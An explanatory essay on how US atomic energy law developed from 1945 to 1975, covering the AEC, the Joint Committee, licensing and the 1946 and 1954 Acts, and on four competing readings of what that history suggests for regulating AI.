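# Atomic energy regulation before the nuclear industry, and what it suggests for AI

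## How atomic energy came under American law, 1945 to 1975

The United States has had a law on atomic energy since 1946, about a decade before any American company sold nuclear electricity. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred control of the field from the Army to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private firms to own reactors and required the AEC both to help the new industry grow and to protect the public from its hazards. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* ended that arrangement by abolishing the AEC, moving its development work to another agency and leaving licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which still handles them.

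### Fission, reactors and bombs

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually breaks into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor holds that average at one, so the fuel gives off steady heat, which a power station uses to make steam and turn a turbine. In a bomb, the average rises well above one for about a millionth of a second.

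Natural uranium can fuel some reactors but cannot be used to make a bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which splits far less readily. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is hard because the two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than one per cent. The wartime plants that separated them were therefore enormous. Most power reactors today use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons use about 90 per cent, but the same kind of plant can produce both.

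The other route to a bomb is plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which fissions readily. Chemists can extract it from the used fuel without any enrichment. A reactor built to supply a city with electricity therefore makes plutonium as it runs, so the law on power stations also dealt with weapons from the start.

Congress based its legal categories on this physics. In 1946 it defined "fissionable material" as plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that the AEC found able to release large amounts of energy through a chain reaction. It put ordinary uranium and its ores in a separate category, "source material", with lighter rules. In 1954 Congress renamed the first category "special nuclear material", the term still in use.

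### What the Manhattan Project left behind

The Manhattan Project was the Army's wartime programme to build the bomb. Its first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The B Reactor at Hanford in Washington State started up on 26 September 1944 to make plutonium, according to a chronology by the NRC. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and physicists designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The government owned these sites but had private companies and universities run most of them, a contractor system that outlived the war. The chemical company DuPont operated Hanford, and the University of California managed Los Alamos.

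By the autumn of 1945 the government had large atomic energy holdings, which Congress later transferred to a civilian agency. The transfer included fissionable material, finished weapons and their parts, processing plants, laboratories, drawings, patents, current contracts, and technical information of every kind, much of it secret. Congress created a legal category for the most sensitive information, "restricted data", which is secret unless the government releases it, no matter who produced it.

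Atomic energy had no commercial products yet, though people talked a lot about possible ones. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (2000), J. Samuel Walker, then the NRC's historian, lists ideas reported in *Newsweek*, including atomic cars and aeroplanes, small power plants for the home, and tiny generators wired into clothing to cool the wearer in summer. Even the enthusiasts accepted that civilian uses were many years away. Profits were even further off. As late as 1957, an American Management Association symposium concluded that the industry was unlikely to offer quick returns for another decade.

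In the opening section of the 1946 Act, Congress acknowledged that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation would need revision from time to time. It also predicted "profound changes in our present way of life".

### Timeline

- October 1945. Allies of President Truman introduce the May-Johnson bill in both houses of Congress. The War Department had drafted it, and it would have kept atomic energy close to the military.
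- 20 December 1945. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduces a rival bill for civilian control. *The McMahon Bill*, a chapter in a history of the Manhattan Project, follows it through seven months of sometimes bitter debate.
- 1 August 1946. Truman signs McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It transfers the atomic programme from the Army to the AEC, makes the government the owner of all fissionable material and creates a congressional committee to oversee the new agency. It leaves no practical room for a private nuclear business.
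- January 1947. The AEC takes over the plants and laboratories.
- December 1953. President Eisenhower, a few months after the first Soviet hydrogen explosion, tells the United Nations that atomic energy can become a "great boon" to mankind.
- 30 August 1954. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 becomes law. Companies may now own reactors if the AEC licenses them, and they gain access to technical data that the 1946 Act had kept from them, while the government keeps title to the nuclear fuel. The AEC acquires the job of encouraging the peaceful industry and the job of policing it.
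- January 1955. The AEC announces a programme of help for companies that will build demonstration power reactors. By August five companies or groups of companies have plans to build, two of them without government assistance.
- 11 October 1974. President Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act. It divides the AEC's work between the NRC, which receives the licensing and regulation of civilian nuclear activities, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which receives nearly everything else, including weapons.
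- 19 January 1975. Both new agencies begin work. ERDA lasts less than three years: on 1 October 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy, as two government historians, Wellock and Boyle (2025), note in *Atomic Fission*, their account of the split.

### The commissions and the committee

The President appointed the AEC's five members with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job. Before 1954 the AEC was mainly an operating agency that made fissionable material and weapons, owned reactors and paid for research. After 1954 it continued this work and also regulated other people's reactors.

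The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the AEC. The House and the Senate normally send bills to their own separate committees, and joint committees only study and advise, but this one could write legislation and received every bill on atomic energy. The law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". It also saw restricted data that other committees did not, which made it hard for anyone else in Congress to contradict it. *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Congressional Research Service, 2004) describes it as the only permanent joint committee of modern times with legislative authority. Scholars have called it the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, although the Congressional Research Service attributes that power to personalities and circumstances rather than design. The committee lasted until 1977.

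The NRC has five members, as the AEC did, and no more than three may belong to one political party. It took over the AEC's licensing staff and powers, and its *Governing Legislation* page still lists the 1954 Act among the agency's fundamental laws. Unlike the AEC, the NRC builds nothing for sale or military use and has no duty to develop nuclear power.

### Licensing

In 1954 Congress made it unlawful to make, own, import or export a reactor without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Firms can make and sell most products without prior approval, and the authorities step in if they find a breach of the rules or if somebody comes to harm. But an activity that requires a licence is illegal until an agency approves a particular applicant, who has to supply the evidence.

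The AEC also continued to oversee licence holders after approval. It could attach conditions to a licence, send inspectors, require reports and change the terms as its rules changed. It could revoke a licence if the holder had made a false statement in the application or broken a condition. No commercial licence could run for more than forty years without renewal.

Walker describes how the AEC licensed power reactors in two stages. A utility first sent the AEC a safety analysis of its proposed plant. The agency's regulatory staff examined the site, design, operating plan and safety features. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, then made its own review. Both reported to the five commissioners, who decided whether to grant a construction permit. Once the utility had built the plant, the AEC checked it against the safety requirements and, if it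 met them, issued an operating licence, which allowed the owner to load fuel and start the reactor.

At the first stage, the applicant did not need a final design, but had to offer "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the chosen site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". The AEC could leave unsettled questions for later. It decided each case separately because nobody yet knew enough about reactors to write general standards. Engineers were still unsure, for instance, how years of radiation would affect the metals inside a reactor. A licensing system of this kind depends on the reviewers' judgment and the information they have. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the Advisory Committee, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

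### Promoting and regulating

The AEC promoted and regulated the same firms, even within the same year. Under its 1955 programme, utilities would pay to build nuclear plants, and the AEC offered to do reactor research for them in its own laboratories, pay for some of their research and waive its charges for the use of nuclear fuel for seven years. The same commissioners also had to decide whether each plant was safe enough to build.

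The 1946 Act already gave the AEC a promotional duty, a statutory instruction to assist private research. In 1954 Congress went further and called for a programme "to encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy. Accounts of the period often leave out the rest of the clause, which limited this encouragement to what was consistent with national defence and with public health and safety. Much of the disagreement among historians and policy analysts is about whether safety limited promotion in practice, as the statute required.

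Almost every safety requirement adds expense or delay, and in a field with few builders a demanding rule may drive some of them out. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". An agency responsible only for safety may also worry about excessive requirements, but unlike the AEC, it does not have to answer to Congress for the number of reactors that companies build.

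The 1974 law divided responsibility for safety between the NRC and ERDA, the development agency. Congress gave ERDA its own safety research and left it responsible for the safe operation of most of its facilities. The NRC could license only a few kinds of ERDA facility, such as demonstration reactors that fed electricity to a utility's grid and certain stores for highly radioactive waste.

### Early authority

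Early authority means legal power that a public body holds over a technology before firms sell it. Authority can be early in this sense even when the science is well developed and firms are already involved. By the summer of 1946, the first reactor was more than three years old, and a year had passed since atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. DuPont and other firms had worked on the bomb as contractors, but they had no atomic products of their own to sell.

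Early authority also covers more than public ownership. The AEC owned almost the whole field in 1947, and from 1954 it could license private reactors. Both powers count as early authority because no company was selling nuclear power when Congress granted them. The NRC's licensing powers in 1975 were largely the same as the AEC's, but the NRC had an established industry to regulate from the start.

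Atomic energy law interests people deciding how to govern artificial intelligence because they face the same question of timing. A government can act while the benefits and dangers of a technology are still largely guesswork, or it can wait until it knows more, by which time companies, customers and investors may have a great deal to lose from new rules. The companies most at issue, the frontier AI developers that train the most capable general-purpose models, already sell their products, so lawmakers could now act early, in the strict sense, only on systems and uses that have yet to come to market. Lawmakers can also copy specific parts of atomic law: a licence, an expert commission, a special category of secret information and a dedicated committee in Congress. In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested a joint committee on intelligence modelled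 on the atomic one, but the Senate left that idea out of the oversight reforms it adopted that October, according to the Congressional Research Service.

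## Four readings of the atomic case

People who cite atomic law in arguments about AI disagree about what that law did, and whether lawmakers should borrow from it depends partly on the answer. Some think the government moved early, stayed in charge and still got an industry. Others think early control stifled the industry. A third group thinks the officials in control became the industry's sponsors. A fourth doubts that we can learn much about AI from the history, whichever account is right. The term "the nuclear model" adds confusion because it may mean the public monopoly of 1946, the licensing law of 1954, today's NRC or the international inspectors in Vienna.

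### An industry under public control

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, read the atomic case favourably in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, November 2025). They credit the 1954 Act with opening atomic energy to private business while keeping it under central federal oversight. By their account, this helped the United States lead safely in civilian and military nuclear technology for generations, despite a hostile rival and a disruptive technology. They think the country is in that position again with AI and needs clear central rules that encourage companies to build.

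The history partly supports them. No company was selling nuclear power in 1954, so none had a business to lose when Congress required a licence. Any firm that wanted a reactor knew before investing that it would need a licence. Firms came forward within months of the AEC's 1955 offer of help, and nuclear plants now generate about a fifth of American electricity.

But de La Bruyère and Picarsic are praising the 1954 law, which loosened government control, not the monopoly that came before it. They also treat helping the industry and supervising it as parts of one sensible policy. Congress separated those jobs in 1974, so the framework they say has guided nuclear development "ever since" has had two rather different regulators, and it matters which one deserves the credit.

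Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, uses the same precedent to argue instead for an AI agency like the NRC. He called for one in June 2026 and again in September, at the top of a list of five demands. Khanna (2026) asked for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes". Developers would need a certificate of containment, covering kill switches and human permission for any rewriting, before releasing a model. Releasing one without a certificate would be a crime. Later in September, Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also cited the NRC as a precedent when proposing a multimember commission for AI in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026).

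Some people in this camp want rules that help American firms stay ahead, and others want an agency that can stop a release. The first group can point to the 1954 Act's clause on encouraging participation, and the second to its licence. Khanna's mention of aeroplanes complicates the comparison, because approval before use is evidently compatible with both a large industry and one that gets few orders. Federal officials must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and the airline industry is enormous, but American utilities have ordered very few reactors since the 1970s.

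### Control that smothered the technology

Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, treated the nuclear commission as a warning in his reply to Khanna's June proposal. James Erwin, who worked on telecommunications policy for the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, treated the AEC as a warning in an opinion piece for The Hill.

Erwin argues against nationalisation. An article carried by Portside urged the United States to "nationalize key parts of AI". In the version Erwin attacks, the government would own the infrastructure and private companies would operate it, which is close to the AEC's contractor system. Erwin prefers "unfettered experimentation driven by market demand", with light regulation.

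In extracts published by Americans for Tax Reform, Erwin argues that the AEC put bombs ahead of electricity, which could have become almost free over time. Erwin also says that the agency tested weapons within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, that hydrogen bomb tests at Bikini Atoll made nearby islands uninhabitable, and that by the 1970s this record had discredited both the agency and nuclear energy. Erwin thinks overregulation is still a problem, and since 1990 the country has closed more nuclear plants than it has opened. Erwin sees a parallel in computing, arguing that the Defense Department limited its early network, ARPANET, to selected research organisations and that government control delayed the internet by as much as 17 years.

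Most of this is evidence against a government that owns a technology and wants it for weapons. The bomb tests were the AEC's own operations and had nothing to do with its rules for utilities. Only the complaint about overregulation applies directly to an agency that licenses private firms, and Erwin makes it in passing. The claim about nearly free electricity is also hard to believe, since most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant.

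The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) makes a better argument by comparing atomic energy with electricity. Electricity was dangerous in 1900 and still is, but industrial countries regulated it by use, putting wiring rules into building codes and toaster rules into product safety law. A Department of Electricity that had to write one code for everything with a battery, a motor or a wire in it would have failed because the job was too complex. In 1946, however, the United States put every use of atomic energy under one agency. According to the essay, many energy analysts blame this centralisation, and the bureaucracy and litigation that grew up around it, for the slow licensing of new plants. The Trump administration has made a similar complaint about the NRC, which it accuses of trying "to insulate Americans from the most remote risks".

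On this view each existing regulator should handle AI in its own field, so factory regulators would also regulate factory robots. The same essay does not argue for leaving companies alone, and it criticises Congress for the tax favours it gave internet businesses from 1998 and officials for letting Uber flout taxi licensing laws. It attributes the decline of nuclear power partly to the AEC and the NRC, but also to the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the counterculture and the fear of nuclear war. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much the single agency contributed.

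The comparison with electricity works best if AI is dangerous in the way wiring is. Bad wiring can burn down a house, and a building inspector can deal with it. A frontier AI developer may sell one model to thousands of businesses in dozens of industries, and if the model itself is dangerous, no single industry's inspector is well placed to find out. The essay dismisses fears of malevolent superintelligence as owing more to science fiction than to science. Readers who take those fears seriously have less reason to trust the comparison with electricity.

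### The industry's sponsor

Erwin thinks the government neglected nuclear electricity, but an older line of criticism holds that the government became too attached to it. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal studied the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy at the height of its power, in a 1961 report and then in a book, *Government of the Atom* (1963). They examined how a committee of Congress had come to share in running an executive agency. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, they wrote that the essence of the committee was "its positive sense of mission". Its members believed in nuclear power, had definite objectives and worked to achieve them.

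Green and Rosenthal describe the committee as fairly passive from 1947 to 1949. After that it began urging "the willing but cautious AEC" to expand its programmes, and in 1955 it tried to speed up civilian nuclear power. It usually defended the AEC from other critics in Congress, especially the House Appropriations Committee, and once won a budget compromise only by keeping the Senate in session until dawn.

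The committee also acquired ways to intervene before the AEC acted. From 1951, the AEC had to submit any plan to exchange restricted data with another country to the committee and wait thirty days before carrying it out. Congress later extended this method to other decisions, including certain payments to contractors. The committee's senators also held the hearings on nominees to the AEC. They agreed to confirm John McCone, who joined the AEC in 1958, only after he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how the AEC should be run. Green and Rosenthal called the result a "legislative-administrative hybrid".

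Some members of the committee were uneasy about its relationship with the AEC. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policy matters belonged to each body. Senator Stuart Symington joined the committee in 1971, after the military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where American atomic weapons were stationed overseas. He was shocked by how close the committee was to the AEC and the Pentagon. More recently, the trade journal Power Magazine called the blurring of executive and legislative authority over the atom "a major mistake".

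This could happen with AI even if nobody is corrupt. Legislators who set up a special body to watch a new technology may come to want the technology to succeed. An agency that depends on those legislators for its powers, its programmes and the confirmation of its leaders then has good reason to share their enthusiasm.

Green and Rosenthal were writing about who made policy, which is a separate question from whether this made anyone less safe. A committee can press for more reactors without the AEC licensing an unsafe one. Admirers have praised the same zeal. In 1962, for example, the political scientist H. L. Nieburg listed almost every development in domestic atomic power among the achievements credited to the committee. The AEC also did not always go along with the committee. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman from 1953 to 1958, withheld information from the committee and fought with its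 members for much of that time.

### A poor comparison

The AEC had a rare and measurable material to control. Several writers doubt that a government could control AI in the same way. Chatham House, a British policy institute, took this view early, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023).

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give three reasons for the claim in their title, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology has only a few uses, and the bomb is the one that matters most in world politics. Second, governments can keep plutonium and enriched uranium from others, but AI has no comparable ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, and a handful of firms dominate their design and manufacture, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers into China, and better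 algorithms can partly make up for a shortage. Third, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its standing. The strategic value of AI rises by degrees, so there is no single threshold that governments could stop countries from crossing.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) stress how widely AI has already spread. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it openly, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. Yet Klyman and Piliero concede more about chips than Horowitz and Kahn do. Both bombs and advanced models need finite physical inputs, they write, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. They think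 governments could limit who builds the most advanced models, but could do almost nothing to stop a finished model from spreading or to make misuse impossible.

Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at the University of Vienna, also distrusts easy comparisons, but for a different reason. Klyman and Piliero write that "hard lines" divide peaceful from military nuclear work and that AI has no such lines. Röhrlich rejects this kind of contrast in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay, and that drawing one took long political, legal and technical negotiation. The founders of the nuclear order also found their technology's future as uncertain as policymakers find AI's today, and several thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. On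 this account, people tend to exaggerate how governable nuclear technology was, which makes AI look more unusual than it is.

All four pieces are mainly about international control, usually on the model of the IAEA. Stopping a technology from crossing borders is much harder than licensing the companies that sell it at home. Horowitz and Kahn even name the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug makers to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, among the better models for AI. The AEC licensed reactors on the same principle. The objections in the four pieces are much stronger against copying the atomic controls on materials than against copying the reactor licence.

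### How researchers have used the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 academic and policy works that are mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz searched two databases of scholarly journals, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that mentioned both artificial intelligence and terms such as "arms control" or "atoms for peace", then followed up their reference lists. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing international law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. Hatz sorted the remaining works by the problem they addressed: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions,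 or safety regulation within a country.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers take concepts from it, such as deterrence, and warnings, for example from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. They also cite such bold plans to get bold proposals about AI taken seriously. The work on domestic safety regulation is the most relevant to the AEC and, as Hatz describes it, quite optimistic. Researchers in this area look to the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration, and several want a single outside body to oversee AI developers. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must.

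The selection rules would exclude a scholar who studied the atomic case and found nothing to recommend, so we cannot use the 43 works to estimate how common that conclusion is. The works also contain little on the AEC's two decades as both promoter and regulator, although much of the disagreement over the atomic case is about those decades. The historical studies concentrate on the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the early 1950s, and the regulatory studies on modern agencies.

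The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to choose precedents by numbers instead of intuition. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) scored every US federal agency they could find data on, using five measures. They scaled each measure linearly from 0 for the lowest agency to 1 for the highest, then ranked the agencies by their average score. The table compares the NRC with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which came first.

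| Measure | NRC | NRC's percentile | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding words in its regulations, such as "shall" and "must" | 597,188 | 97 | 4,823,377 |
| Staff with a doctorate | 8.15% | 88 | 12.80% |
| Large fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500 | $55 million | 48 | $36.8 billion |
| Terms for risk assessment in its regulations | 392 | 98 | 409 |
| Terms for the analysis of uncertainty in its regulations | 14 | 98 | 94 |

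The NRC finished at about the 97.5th percentile, eleventh among the 21 agencies in the top 5 per cent. It did badly only on enforcement, where the percentile also reflects the number of very large fines. But fines are a crude measure of a licensing agency's power over companies. Anderson-Samways and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration generally makes companies suspend sales of dangerous products instead of fining them. The NRC can likewise order a reactor to shut down, which the study's data would not record.

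The NRC's high scores are just as open to interpretation. Khanna might see thorough rules in the agency's 597,188 binding words, while Erwin would probably see the overregulation he complains of. Counting words also ranked some odd precedents near the top, including a regulation on train horns and another on hemp farming. The researchers say they were looking for cases worth studying and were not endorsing any agency. They also tried to measure attention to rare catastrophes, which is a large part of a nuclear regulator's job, but dropped the results because expert raters agreed no better than chance on which terms to count. When they asked five specialists which agencies deal well with such risks, two said that none do and one named the NRC.

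### Where the readings part

A good deal of the argument turns on matters of fact, which evidence from the period and from AI today can help to settle.

- Did early control last once companies wanted reactors? The favourable reading needs the AEC to have kept real authority over firms after 1954, and to have used it when they objected.
- Did the split of 1974 free the regulator from pressure to promote the industry? Khanna and Sunstein point to the nuclear regulator as a model, so their case depends on whether the NRC escaped the pressures on its predecessor.
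- Did regulation stop construction? Erwin and Scholl need the rules to have done much of the damage themselves. High interest rates, weak demand for electricity and badly managed projects are the main rival explanations.
- Does AI offer the same levers? In 1946 the government already held the material, the plants and most of the secrets. An AI agency would have to work with whatever it could license, count or inspect, and chips are the usual candidate.

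## What the 1946 Act controlled, and why Congress could pass it

Congress argued about the first atomic energy law for ten months, but very little of the argument concerned private companies. Both main bills gave the government control of almost the whole field. They differed over whether soldiers or civilians would run it and how freely scientists could discuss their work.

### Soldiers or civilians

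The War Department began planning for peacetime control in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, according to *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation by the NRC historians Mazuzan and Walker. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the department's bill in October 1945. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have held the powerful posts in a new commission, and the President could have appointed military officers to both in some circumstances, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The commission would have had sole custody of the raw materials, plants, technical information and patents involved in making fissionable material.

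May allowed one day of public hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. Other veterans of the project, such as Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, protested and lobbied, and May held a second day little more than a week later. Secrecy was one of their main complaints. The bill would have punished security violations with up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, though the Nuclear Museum gives the prison term as five years. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge had put up with military control of research during the war but saw no reason for it in peacetime. They also pointed out that the commission could use its own security rules to hide decisions from likely critics. The Nuclear Museum quotes Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor who advised the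 scientists, objecting to Congress passing judgement on how research "can be best carried out".

Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and (with misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer thought the bill acceptable, but the scientists who opposed it organised well for people new to politics. Their Federation of Atomic Scientists had a small office in Washington and one secretary, and it had the support of the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the trade unions of the Congress of Industrial Organizations. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre. Truman withdrew his support for it. Brien McMahon, then a first-term senator, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee, became its chairman, and produced the rival bill in December.

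*The Manhattan Project* lists several of Groves's objections to McMahon's bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and its military representation too small, and he wanted the armed forces, not civilians, to keep the finished weapons. He also opposed full-time commissioners because he expected more eminent people to accept a part-time post. Truman (1946) disagreed with him about civilian control and part-time commissioners. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, he asked for an all-civilian, full-time commission, though he would have preferred three members rather than five.

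The senators settled the military question with the Vandenberg amendment, which created a Military Liaison Committee of officers from the War and Navy Departments. The AEC had to consult the committee on anything the committee considered a military matter, including the making and storage of bombs. The officers could not overrule the AEC themselves, but if they objected to what it was doing, they could go to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy. A secretary who agreed with them could take the dispute to the President for a final decision.

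The Senate approved the bill on 1 June 1946. The House then passed a version that put one military representative on the commission itself. The senators rejected this, Time reported, and the House gave way in the conference between the two chambers.

The scientists won on civilian control but did less well on secrecy. Late changes to the bill that became the Act added heavy punishments for passing on atomic secrets, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a short history begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein. The scientists had protested against a ten-year sentence in the Army's earlier bill, but the Act allowed the death penalty in the worst cases.

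The delay also meant that for well over a year after the war, nobody knew who would run the laboratories and plants. Staff left, and managers put off construction and development. By the time the AEC took over, Mazuzan and Walker write, the programme had lost a good deal of momentum.

### What the Act covered

Section 2 gave the five commissioners some protection from the White House by letting the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This protection was weaker at first, because the terms of all commissioners appointed in the first two years expired at the end of that period. Later members had five-year terms, staggered so that one expired each year. A general manager, also appointed by the President, ran the agency from day to day. Truman appointed four Republicans and an independent, David Lilienthal, as chairman. Lilienthal was the head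 of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company.

Sections 4 and 5 created the monopoly. They made it a crime for anyone but the AEC to own a plant for making fissionable material, except for research facilities too slow to make enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The government owned fissionable material, including any that a private laboratory might lawfully make in future, though the laboratory could keep it with the AEC's permission. Americans also could not take part in producing fissionable material abroad.

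Congress was less strict about ordinary uranium and thorium. Private owners could hold them, but nobody could transfer or receive more than trivial quantities of mined ore without a licence. Congress also reserved the uranium on public land for the government, subject to existing claims, and authorised the AEC to seize deposits elsewhere if it paid for them.

Section 7 required a licence to use fissionable material or atomic energy, or to make equipment for doing so, except in research and medical treatment. Congress was worried about monopolies in this future market as well as about bombs, so licences had to be non-exclusive, and licensees had to hand over any technical information the AEC thought would help others enter the field. If a licence might help one firm dominate, the AEC had to refuse it or attach conditions, after consulting the Attorney General.

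The secrecy rules in section 10 applied to civilian work too. Restricted data covered the design and use of weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material "in the production of power". Disclosing such data with intent to help a foreign nation carried up to twenty years in prison. If the intent was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Someone who merely had reason to believe the disclosure would have one of these effects faced up to ten years. The FBI had to investigate people before they could see the data. The AEC could not share information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

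*Patents and Atomic Energy*, by Newman and Miller, explains at length the three ways Congress treated patents. James Newman had been counsel to McMahon's committee, so the article partly defends his own side's work. Section 11 abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. If an invention had other uses, the patent lapsed only for the atomic ones. For example, the maker of a patented vacuum pump could still enforce its patent, except against those using the pump to separate uranium.

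Patents had no force in nuclear research. A physicist could build a copy of a patented cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, but could not make one to sell to another laboratory. An inventor could still patent anything else, such as a small reactor to drive a ship, but the AEC could declare the patent "affected with the public interest", which let any firm with a section 7 licence use the invention for a reasonable royalty. Newman and Miller admit that leaving medical devices out of this rule was a blunder. The rule covered only licensed uses, and medical devices needed no section 7 licence, so the inventor of an atomic cancer treatment could charge whatever patients would pay.

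Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in section 15 to oversee all this. No party could have more than five of the nine members from either chamber, and the committee could hire its own experts and summon witnesses. Mazuzan and Walker could not find out who came up with the idea for the committee. They suppose that legislators wanted some control over an agency to which they were giving such large powers. Until 1954 the committee had little legislation to write, and it mattered more as a watchdog over an agency that did most of its work in secret.

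### The ninety-day report

Section 7(b) is the part of the Act that deals most directly with a technology whose effects nobody could yet predict. When the AEC judged that a civilian use had become "of practical value", it had to write a report that set out the facts, estimated the social, political, economic and international effects, and recommended any new laws the use might require. The President would then send the report to Congress with his own recommendations. The AEC could not license the use until ninety days after that, not counting long adjournments.

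If Congress did nothing during the ninety days, the AEC could begin licensing. The procedure gave legislators a warning, an official forecast and three months to act, and it made the people who knew most about the technology responsible for the forecast.

The AEC seems never to have filed a section 7(b) report. The best evidence is a policy statement that the Joint Committee released on 26 May 1953, in which the AEC concluded that the time for such a report was "not yet at hand" because practical nuclear power was still some years off. *Industrial Atomic Power*, a news article from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), prints the statement in full. There is no sign of a report from the remaining fifteen months before Congress replaced the Act, when the AEC was asking for new legislation instead. So no company could lawfully have received a section 7 licence before the middle of 1953, and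 probably none ever did.

The drafters had assumed that a use would become practical first and be licensed afterwards. By 1953 the AEC thought private firms should own reactors in order to make nuclear power practical, but section 7(b) did not allow for this. The AEC could not license those firms until it had reported that power reactors were of practical value, which it did not believe. It therefore asked Congress for a separate interim law. The new Act kept the old phrase in a section headed "Finding of Practical Value" (U.S. Congress, 1954). But the broad study of social and political effects that legislators had ordered in 1946 apparently never reached them.

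### A company that wants a reactor in 1947

Suppose an electrical company decided in early 1947 to build a reactor and sell the power. The table follows the project from the mine to the customer.

| What the company needs | Where the Act stops it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Section 5(b): it cannot receive mined uranium without a licence | Apply for a licence, or prospect on private land |
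| Enriched fuel | Section 5(a): the AEC owns all of it and distributes it only for research, medical treatment or a licensed use | Ask for a research quantity, too small for a weapon |
| Design data | Section 10: data on producing power from fissionable material are restricted | Work for the AEC with staff whom the FBI has investigated |
| A reactor | Section 4: only the AEC can own one that makes a bomb's worth of plutonium in a reasonable time | Own a small research reactor |
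| Permission to run it | Section 7: no licence before a report to Congress, and none if the reactor makes fissionable material | Run experiments, which need no section 7 licence |
| Electricity to sell | Section 7(d): the lawful source is spare energy from the AEC's own production plants | Buy that energy and resell it at a reasonable price |

The company could not avoid the Act's controls by choosing a different fuel. On natural or slightly enriched uranium, a reactor big enough for a power station makes tens of kilograms of plutonium a year, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six. The Act therefore classed the power station as a plant for producing fissionable material, which the AEC had to own. Highly enriched uranium would produce much less plutonium because it contains very little uranium-238. But it is itself bomb material, and section 5 barred the AEC from giving any applicant enough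 of it to make a weapon.

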